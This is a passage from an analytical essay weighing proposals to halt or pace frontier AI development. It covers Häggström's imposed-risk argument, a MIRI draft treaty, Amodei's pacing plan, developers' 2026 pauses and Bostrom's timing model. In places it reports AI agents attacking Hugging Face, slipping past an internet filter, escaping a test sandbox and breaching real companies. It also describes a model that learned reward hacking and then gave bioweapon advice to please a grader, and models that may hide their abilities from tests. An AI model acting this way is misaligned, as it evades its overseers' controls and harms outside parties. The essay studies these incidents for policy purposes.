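Häggström thinks three differences between the cases strengthen Altman's duty to hold back. The taxi passengers know the probability of a crash, whereas nobody has a reliable figure for the risk from AI. AI puts eight billion lives at stake, compared with four lives in the taxi. The taxi driver also asked the passengers whether they accepted the risk, while Altman has not asked the people he puts at risk.

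The comparison is weaker on the benefits. Refusing the jump is easy partly because it would save only five minutes. If one passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital was across the canal, the family might reasonably tell the driver to jump. Häggström grants that GPT-5 could do far more good than a shorter taxi ride, but he still puts the possible harm many orders of magnitude higher. People who think that delaying AI will cost lives now would dispute the size of that gap.

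The second premise, that the danger is serious, relies on two claims. The first is that people can build, perhaps soon, machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to seize control of the world. The second is that such a machine may put other goals ahead of human welfare unless its developers prevent this. Many researchers take this possibility seriously. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences. Asked to suppose that someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more. These numbers are educated guesses, but the argument requires only that nobody can responsibly dismiss them.

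The case for stopping doesn't require the risk to be zero. Häggström wouldn't object to a one in 10³⁰ chance that GPT-5 ends civilisation, since crossing the street probably endangers the world more. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000 (eight billion divided by a million), which he calls a lot for a single product. He doesn't argue for forbidding the release on that basis, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to well-known paradoxes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI, and put his own at 2 per cent. Häggström doesn't state his, but he thinks the present risk is well into double digits.

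He also warns against applying such a limit to each model separately. If every release carries a probability p of ending humanity, the chance of surviving n releases is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2 per cent, this chance falls below one half by the 35th release. The formula treats the risk from each release as independent, which probably overstates the total, since a training method that made one model safe would tend to make the next one safe too. But he is right that the total risk is what matters, and that no developer is responsible for keeping it within a limit.

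Häggström supports the premise that present methods cannot show the risk is small by pointing to weaknesses in the tests that companies run before release. No finite set of tests covers everything a model will meet in use, and people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A model that can recognise a test may hide its abilities, so testers can trust the results only if they already know that the model isn't deceiving them. Testers also have to run the model, which may itself be dangerous. The breaches of July 2026 support this last point, since they all happened during tests.

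None of this shows that the risk is large, and Häggström accepts that no model released so far has caused a society-wide disaster. The argument therefore depends on its fourth premise, that developers bear the burden of proof. Drug companies already bear that burden, but most other manufacturers don't, so the premise is reasonable only if the danger is as serious as described in the second premise.

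People have gone ahead without such proof before. In 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The three who looked into it thought this very unlikely, but they still called further work on the question "highly desirable" in their report, which is dated a year after the test.

### What the proposed halts would cover

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it,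 including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

The prohibition would not apply to other AI tools. But its single-sentence text doesn't specify which current work counts as developing superintelligence or who would decide that the conditions had been met. Readers have understood it in very different ways. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thought any reasonable implementation would have little effect on AI development for the next few years. A signatory writing in Asia Times called it a demand for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners had sought in 2023.

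Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted a treaty that is much more precise. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.
- American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.
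- Anyone may train below 10²² FLOP without asking.
- Existing models may stay in use, but nobody may add more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to them.
- Owners of more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, must keep it at a monitored site.

The treaty would also restrict research on better AI chips and on more efficient ways to train general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues dislike this part but think the rest would fail without it. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 10²² in four years. Someone with 16 H100s, the most the treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored, could then train it in about a week. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue, and officials could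 let some of these projects exceed the limits.

The draft, from November 2025, relies on Scher and colleagues' view that the models of the time were probably not capable enough for their use alone to bring superintelligence much closer. That assumption now looks weaker. They warn that once using a model can cause a catastrophe, governments will have to control use as well as training. The attack on Hugging Face needed no new training run, so governments adopting the draft today would have to ask whether it leaves too much use unrestricted.

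Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the halt. Researchers would need a track record of several years of solving alignment problems, and would have to agree that their methods work. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. Meeting these conditions could take decades. The conditions appear in the explanation that accompanies the draft treaty, but the article on the treaty's duration says only that it is unlimited.

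### Whether eight billion people could agree

In medicine, informed consent means that a patient learns the risks of a treatment and can then accept or refuse it. Häggström doubts that this can work for AI. If everyone on Earth could refuse, a single refusal would stop development, and the same rule would have stopped most of the engineering that made people richer. But if people can't opt out, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued, we shouldn't call it informed consent. The first premise therefore can't mean that every person must agree, because that would also forbid dams and airports.

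Häggström thinks developers still need collective consent. He would look for it in democratic elections where AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters understood the subject, but in 2025 he saw none. He adds that even a successful transition to advanced AI would upend people's working lives, so going ahead without asking them looks unjust even if nobody dies.

An election would be a better authority than one chief executive. But about 96 per cent of the world's population lives outside the United States, where most of the leading companies are, and would have no vote. A majority also has no right to impose some risks on a minority. A town may vote for a road on which somebody will eventually be killed, but few people think it may vote to test a dangerous drug on all its residents, including those who voted against it.

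The *Statement* asks for less than consent, since "buy-in" could mean anything from a referendum to a favorable opinion poll. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, uses the stronger word, criticizing companies for proceeding without "broad public consent". Still, there is good reason to require scientific agreement as well as public support, because people can give informed consent only to a risk that someone can describe to them. If nobody can say whether the chance of extinction is one in a thousand or one in four, even an enthusiastic public doesn't know what risk it is accepting.

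Someone might reply that we accept the risk of driving on much the same terms, since nobody asks pedestrians for permission. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, or roughly one in 8,500. Over an 80-year lifetime, the risk is nearly 1 per cent, about the same as jumping the bridge.

So driving and AI must differ in more than the size of the risk to each person. Drivers endanger one another, and nearly everyone gains something from the roads, whereas a handful of companies are creating the risk from AI. This difference would shrink if the benefits of AI spread as widely as those of roads, but another would remain. Road deaths happen separately, over many years, so society can respond to them by, for example, lowering the speed limit. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it. Driving therefore gives us little reason to accept a gamble with everyone's life at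 once, though it undermines the simpler claim that nobody may ever impose a 1 per cent risk of death.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have stopped potentially dangerous work before. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would insert DNA from cancer-causing and other animal viruses. Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments.

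The request had no legal force, but researchers worldwide appear to have kept to it for the roughly seven months it lasted. In February 1975, some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, under precautions that depended on how dangerous each experiment seemed, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested the danger was smaller than people had feared.

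Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions voluntarily. It is also evidence that a halt can end. But the biologists only postponed a few kinds of experiment for some months, in a field where governments provided most of the money and no large company's income depended on the results. The halt that MIRI wants would stop the main work of some of the world's most valuable companies, perhaps for decades.

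A more awkward difference for supporters of the argument is that the scientists at Asilomar resumed without first showing that the risk was small. They had containment they trusted, and much of the evidence that the work was safe came later, from doing it. The fourth premise, applied strictly, would have kept the moratorium in place. A defender of the AI halt can answer that a weakened bacterium dies outside the laboratory whatever anyone does, and that developers have no equally dependable barrier for a capable AI agent. In July 2026, OpenAI tried and failed to isolate its 1,200 agents from one another.

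The scientists at Asilomar also made their decision without asking the public. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT the next year. A board of local residents spent months hearing evidence, then recommended that the work go ahead with extra safeguards. This process was close to the informed collective decision that Häggström wants, although it covered one city and a risk that experts could explain fairly well.

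### Whether a halt would ever end

Some critics think no developer could ever meet the standard of proof. If a model may be hiding its intentions, we would see good behaviour in a test whether or not it was safe. Häggström raises this objection to the companies' tests, and it may apply to any test people could devise.

Supporters reply that they are asking for less than certainty. The *Statement* calls for scientific consensus, and MIRI's researchers ask for a good record over some years. Even these standards could be very hard to meet. A determined minority could prevent a consensus, and Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in more advanced models, which their treaty would stop anyone from training. Researchers could still study existing models and ask for exemptions for safety tests, but the halt would keep them from gathering some of the evidence needed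 to end it.

A blunter reply is that the difficulty of showing an aircraft is safe doesn't give a company the right to fly passengers without showing it. This seems right, but it means accepting that the halt might last indefinitely. Defenders of the halt then have to count everything that people would lose by never having the technology, and the argument from imposed risk provides no way to do that.

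Other critics worry that a halt would outlast the reasons for it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down its oldest nuclear reactors for a planned three months. The government then decided to give up nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in 2023. Some American politicians already want to go further than the *Statement*. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives the bill little chance in the present Congress, but Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

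The halt in MIRI's draft treaty could also be hard to lift. Countries would review the treaty every three years, but either the United States or China could veto any loosening of it. Factories would also keep making AI chips during the halt. The more chips they made, the more AI capabilities might jump once training resumed, which would give officials a reason to wait longer.

Scher and colleagues worry at least as much that the treaty would collapse too soon, because a government might leave it or cheat. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban a class of nuclear missiles indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019. Supporters of a halt can add that stopping for too long is easier to correct than stopping too briefly. This is a good answer as long as the people living under the halt can still lift it. It would be more convincing if the treaty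 itself set the conditions for ending the halt, and if someone other than the two governments enforcing it judged whether those conditions had been met.

### The powers a halt would need

Inspecting data centres would not require unusual powers. International inspectors already monitor more than 700 nuclear sites, and the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. Controlling research is more troubling. MIRI's draft would require states to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Officials might interview former researchers in the restricted fields and track where they work. The Sanders bill includes prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. A government could use such powers to intimidate scientists.

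Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse parts of their plan, but they think the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that followed its instructions, perhaps ten people or fewer would control the most powerful technology in history. That is a good reason not to let a company build one, but it doesn't show that every power in the draft is necessary. Scher and colleagues say that narrower authority and more openness would reduce the danger of abuse.

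The draft also allows force as a last resort. If there were credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, any member state could sabotage that country's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even if it had never signed the treaty. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the treaty's Executive Council would review it afterwards. But at first the council would consist only of the United States and China and would act by consensus, so either could probably block a finding against itself.

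Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war, exposing millions of people to a grave risk of death without their agreement. The first premise of the argument for a halt therefore counts against some ways of enforcing one. Supporters might answer that the threat of force would make its use unlikely, or that a small risk of war is better than a larger risk of extinction. If they give the second answer, they abandon the principle that nobody may impose such risks without consent and compare the risks instead, as many opponents of a halt do when they defend continuing. Inspections and trade sanctions would avoid the problem, but a country willing to endure the sanctions could carry on training.

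## The case for tightening safeguards while development continues

Many people who build frontier AI want its development to slow down without stopping, an approach supporters call pacing. They would let developers keep training new models, but only as fast as the developers can make them safe, and with stricter safeguards as the models become more dangerous.

The word comes from *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, while Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, gives 1,324. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. The signatories ask the US government to back international work on the technical means and institutions for controlling the pace of automated AI development,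 but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Amodei did ask for that in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two things had persuaded him. AI models were speeding up the work of building their own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, no better behaved, could hijack computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Still, he wrote, "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

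- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company takes in a team of them, with continuing access much like an employee's.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

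In his November sequel, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

### How a conditional commitment works

That last promise is a conditional commitment, meaning a promise to stop if something specified happens. Developers have usually made such promises in more detail, with four parts. OpenAI's treatment of its model Astra, which it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026), shows how they fit together:

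1. **A capability threshold.** OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a Critical level for hacking. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when someone gives it only a general goal.
2. **A test.** OpenAI ran Astra on public and private sets of hacking problems, and experts set it against a well-protected web browser and operating system. Astra broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.
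3. **A required safeguard.** At this level, OpenAI has to guard against attackers who use the model and against the model's own unauthorised actions, both before and after release.
4. **A halt if the safeguard is missing.** On 7 August OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in Astra, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

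OpenAI tightened safeguards before it was sure the model warranted a Critical rating, which it settled on three weeks later, on 1 September. A developer that waited for proof would have kept using the model under weaker protection during those weeks.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally worked in much the same way. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy matched levels of ability to required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, a pledge it withdrew in February 2026. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. If a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would pause, and other developers would pause related work once they heard about it.

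The commitment protects people only if the threshold comes early enough. The developer has to run the test and build the safeguard in the time it takes models to get from the threshold to the level of ability at which they are dangerous without the safeguard. If that would take six months at the current pace and progress doubles in speed, the developer has three. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. A developer that doesn't lower its thresholds as progress accelerates is in effect weakening its commitment.

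### Why not stop altogether

Part of the moral case for pacing is that people learn to make AI safe by working on real systems. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not deceive people or carry out attacks to any significant degree. He writes that studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

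An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports him. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for success. Sometimes the model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real training environments that allowed reward hacking. In later simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and gave advice on building bioweapons to please a grader. Before this training, the same model did nothing so severe in the simulated hacking tests. Flawed training environments can apparently produce behaviour like that seen in July, which gives developers a place to look for the cause.

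But a supporter of a halt could accept all this. Anthropic did the experiment on a model it already had, and MIRI's draft treaty would let researchers keep studying existing models. The argument from learning therefore justifies keeping today's models, but it justifies building stronger ones only if researchers need them to learn what comes next. They may well need them, since even MIRI's researchers expect the hardest problems to appear in more advanced models. But the argument includes no standard for deciding when people have learned enough from one model to build another.

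Supporters of pacing also argue that if each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, its failures should be only somewhat worse, and people can fix the cause before the next step. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, yet it changed how two companies train their models. The argument depends on danger growing fairly smoothly, and the evidence for that is mixed. When Anthropic later examined its own breaches closely, it found more serious forms of faults it had already described in its system cards, so there had been some warning. But it admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed faults this severe. Small steps also don't help if one of them goes past the point where people can still correct a mistake.

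The remaining argument is that milder safeguards are more likely to be adopted. Suppose that a strict law would prevent 90 per cent of the expected harm but has a one in ten chance of passing, while a milder law would prevent 30 per cent and has a seven in ten chance. On average, the strict law then prevents 9 per cent of the harm and the milder one 21 per cent. These numbers are invented, but real proposals show a similar contrast. Six companies signed the White House accord, whereas the Sanders bill has little chance in the present Congress. Reformers who care about the people at risk therefore have good reason to prefer the milder rule, provided that it doesn't make the stricter one harder to pass later.

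It matters who makes this argument, however. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1992), G. A. Cohen imagined a kidnapper who reasons that children should be with their parents, that these parents will get their child back only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. Both premises may be true, but the kidnapper makes the second one true. A legislator can fairly say that a strict law would fail because the companies would fight it, since she doesn't control them, but a chief executive who says the same should explain why his company would fight. But Amodei's main stated objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

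### The pauses of 2026

If pacing works, developers should notice problems, stop the affected work and resume only after fixing them. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in 2026. OpenAI described its first pauses in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and gave an update in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI paused training again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. It reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It is unclear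 whether OpenAI has since resumed.

| Work that stopped | What prompted this | How long it lasted | What had to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and early signs of Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements, with evidence from smaller runs |
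| OpenAI: training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | The September incident or the summer's probing, depending on the report | Unclear | Additional safeguards |
| OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns among its researchers, according to KTVU | Open-ended when announced | A better balance between ability and unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own | Claude's breaches of real companies | Both running again by 31 August | Real-time blocking, stronger isolation and rules for outside testers |
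| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | The same | Several weeks, with some environments still closed on 31 August | Real-time monitoring, and a manual review of some environments |

These pauses count in favour of the gradual position, because the companies gave up something to make repairs. OpenAI says its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, an earlier OpenAI model without its usual safeguards went after forbidden targets in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra did so in none.

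Accidents, though, prompted most of the pauses, rather than the thresholds in conditional commitments. Astra's rating did come from a commitment working as designed, but the attack on Hugging Face came first, and the agents responsible ran on models that OpenAI had not placed at the Critical level. OpenAI also had not applied its monitoring to every test and training run in which a model could use tools.

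Anthropic caught some problems earlier. In February, it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that the model was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, a habit it had picked up from tasks that mentioned one. In April, when staff were producing new training environments faster than they could check them, the company froze all changes to the environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults and put those back only after fixing them. No outsider had forced it to take either step. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

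Anthropic's investigation of the breaches is more troubling. The search for its July report missed a set of records, which staff discovered in August while assembling material for METR's independent review of the incidents. Those records contained a fourth breach, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious. It had first explained the breaches mainly as operational failures in which Claude believed it was in a simulation. After closer study, it withdrew part of that explanation and concluded that Claude had been too ready to explain away evidence that its targets were real. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this. But it found the fourth breach because it was preparing for an outside review, which is some evidence that companies correct their own mistakes better under outside inspection.

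Outsiders also learned of some pauses only afterwards. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, it disclosed that it had suspended higher-risk training for several weeks. The statements are compatible because the suspension covered only part of the training, but outsiders could not compare them until 31 August.

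None of this slowed AI by much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated how long dangerous abilities would be postponed by Anthropic's more recent decision to put off training its next model by at least six weeks. His median estimate is only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay may still have been worthwhile, since Amodei says it helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. But a plan for pacing is supposed to slow the frontier as well as provide time for repairs.

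### When developers set their own limits

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that the commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. One advantage of coordinated pacing, according to Amodei, is that it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei may be sincere, but the arrangement would still suit whichever company was ahead.

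A developer that makes a conditional commitment keeps control over it in three ways. It decides which abilities have thresholds and how high they are. It designs and runs most of the tests, then judges whether its safeguards are good enough, as OpenAI did when it concluded that Astra was safe enough to release. It can also rewrite the commitment. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework and presented the revision as a tightening, but a company can also loosen its rules when they become burdensome.

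Amodei recommends that the law make companies wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build its successors. His own company, Anthropic, has adopted a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest he recommends, though it describes this as an experiment and may lengthen it. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the shorter one by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it as progress accelerated.

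Supporters of pacing reasonably reply that somebody has to write the first standards and that developers know their own systems best. Much of the evidence against self-regulation also comes from reports that the companies chose to publish. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license, backed by the power to block a model. Voluntary standards are meant to help while legislators work on this.

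Mowshowitz supports these measures but asks who will audit the companies' risk assessments and decide whether they are adequate. He says Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it follows in practice. If so, a company could meet a legal duty to assess risk by producing a document that has little influence on its decisions.

Lifland thinks disputes over which models to block are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would still give the government that power, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. But he sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because an inspector can check whether a company is within a cap without deciding how dangerous each model is. However, a cap would also hold back harmless research,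 and it would do nothing about a dangerous model that already exists.

Governments can already stop developers in some circumstances. In 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its abilities. Export controls are a poor tool for judging safety in general, but these cases make it harder to argue that only the companies themselves can impose a pause.

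The objection seems right. A threshold that a company can set, measure and move is weak protection when keeping it becomes expensive. But it is still better than none, because staff and critics can hold the company to it. Whether it is good enough depends on how soon someone outside the company takes over judging whether the threshold has been crossed.

### Whether interim rules would end

Temporary arrangements often last. Robert Peel revived Britain's income tax in 1842 for three years, and Parliament has renewed it ever since, though it is still formally temporary. Voluntary thresholds could also last, especially as companies build teams and products around them, which is the lock-in Barrett describes. Each pause that ends without disaster may also persuade legislators that the companies have the risks under control.

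An expiry date is the obvious remedy and appeals to experimentalists, but it can remove a protection as easily as improve one. In 1994 the US Congress banned the sale of many new semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban lapse. Legislators can avoid this by putting the expiry date on the permission rather than the safeguard. For example, a law could let developers approve their own training runs until the end of 2028 and require outside approval after that unless the legislature voted otherwise. Companies that liked the interim rule would have to win a vote to keep it, so delay would no longer help them.

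It can also help for developers to publish in advance what must change before they resume a particular kind of work. Researchers who run drug trials state what will count as success before they see the results, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose a measure that the drug happens to pass. Anthropic did something similar internally earlier in 2026, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before going back. OpenAI, by contrast, worked out some of its requirements for resuming training while it was paused. That was reasonable after an unforeseen accident, but it left outsiders with nothing to check the decision against.

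Fixed conditions can miss risks that nobody foresaw. A list written in 2025 would probably have left out a thousand agents co-operating on an unauthorised message board. A law could therefore let a developer or regulator tighten the conditions immediately, but require notice and an outsider's consent to loosen them. Amodei's plan would allow some tightening by letting an agency lengthen the waiting period substantially and by making federal law a minimum that individual states could exceed in most areas.

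How much this matters depends on how long the interim lasts. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two, well used, would greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, and that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible while it seeks an agreement with China. People might reasonably accept imperfect rules for a short time if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, those rules would govern most of the dangerous period, and being temporary would do little to excuse their faults.

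## The case that delay wrongs people alive now

Supporters of a halt and supporters of pacing both want more time to make AI safe. If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it means more people will die before the cures arrive. Some critics conclude that delay wrongs those people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to make people worry about AI, has worked out this loss of life in detail in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026).

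### A break-even sum

A simple sum shows how much safety a delay has to bring to be worth its cost in lives. About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom, which makes 62 million a year. The United Nations put the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024, so roughly 0.75 per cent of people die each year. (The population is now closer to 8.3 billion, but that changes the percentage by less than 0.01.)

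Suppose a developer could launch a system today that would end all death if it were safe and kill everyone if it were not. During a one-year delay, 62 million people would die. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average, so the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.75 points. By the same calculation, a ten-year halt would have to lower the risk by about 7.5 points, and the two-month delay that Lifland expects from Amodei's proposed waiting period would have to lower it by only an eighth of a point.

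This sum counts every life equally and leaves out people not yet born. It also assumes that the system would work perfectly and that waiting carries no other dangers. The answer moves when any of these assumptions changes:

| Change to the assumptions | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 points |
| A safe system would prevent only half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
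| The catastrophe would kill only half of humanity | 1.5 points |
| A 20 per cent risk would remain after the delay, so some of those saved by an earlier launch would have died in the catastrophe | 0.6 points |
| Waiting a year adds a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction from some other cause | 0.85 points |
| We count years of life, and a safe system gives each person it saves 10 more years, while a catastrophe costs each victim 40 | 0.19 points |
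| Extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also prevents future generations | 0.08 points |

Counting years makes a large difference because most people who die in a given year are old. But if AI stopped ageing altogether, old people who died before then would lose as many years as young people, and the answer would return to 0.75. A slow roll-out matters less than one might expect, because even if the cures took a decade to reach everyone, launching a year later would still delay them by a year.

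Nobody knows whether a year of safety work would lower the risk by 0.75 points. But in this calculation, whether to wait depends on how much waiting would reduce the risk, as well as on how large the risk is. If the risk is 40 per cent and nothing can reduce it, waiting a year loses 62 million lives for no benefit, whereas a risk of 5 per cent can justify a year's wait if the year would halve it.

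### The comparison with risky surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient will probably die within months. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds, he gains many healthy years. Bostrom thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which opponents of superintelligence sometimes use, because Russian roulette leaves out the disease. For humanity, the disease is ageing and everything else that kills us. In reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

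He considers only the interests of people who already exist, which makes the paper an exercise in the person-affecting view. In a reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible one and is therefore worth working out. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether AI systems have moral status.

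His first model allows only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If a safe superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, the yearly risk of death would be about 0.07 per cent, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40. This is true for any x below 97 per cent.

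The figure is so high because the possible gain is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good. Since nobody has to choose between building superintelligence now and never building it, the result mostly shows that a permanent ban would be very bad for people alive today if AI could end ageing.

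### How long to wait

Bostrom's later models ask when to launch. In the simplest, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year, while people go on dying. The model uses these quantities:

- p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today.
- r is the rate at which the risk falls. If it falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).
- m₀ is each person's yearly risk of death before the launch, set at 1/40.
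- m₁ is the same risk after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400.

If the launch happens after t years, the average person can expect this many more years of life:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first part is the years a person lives before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. E(t) is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is about 19 per cent if safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year. Under the model, it is therefore best to wait eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and to launch at once if it starts at 5 per cent.

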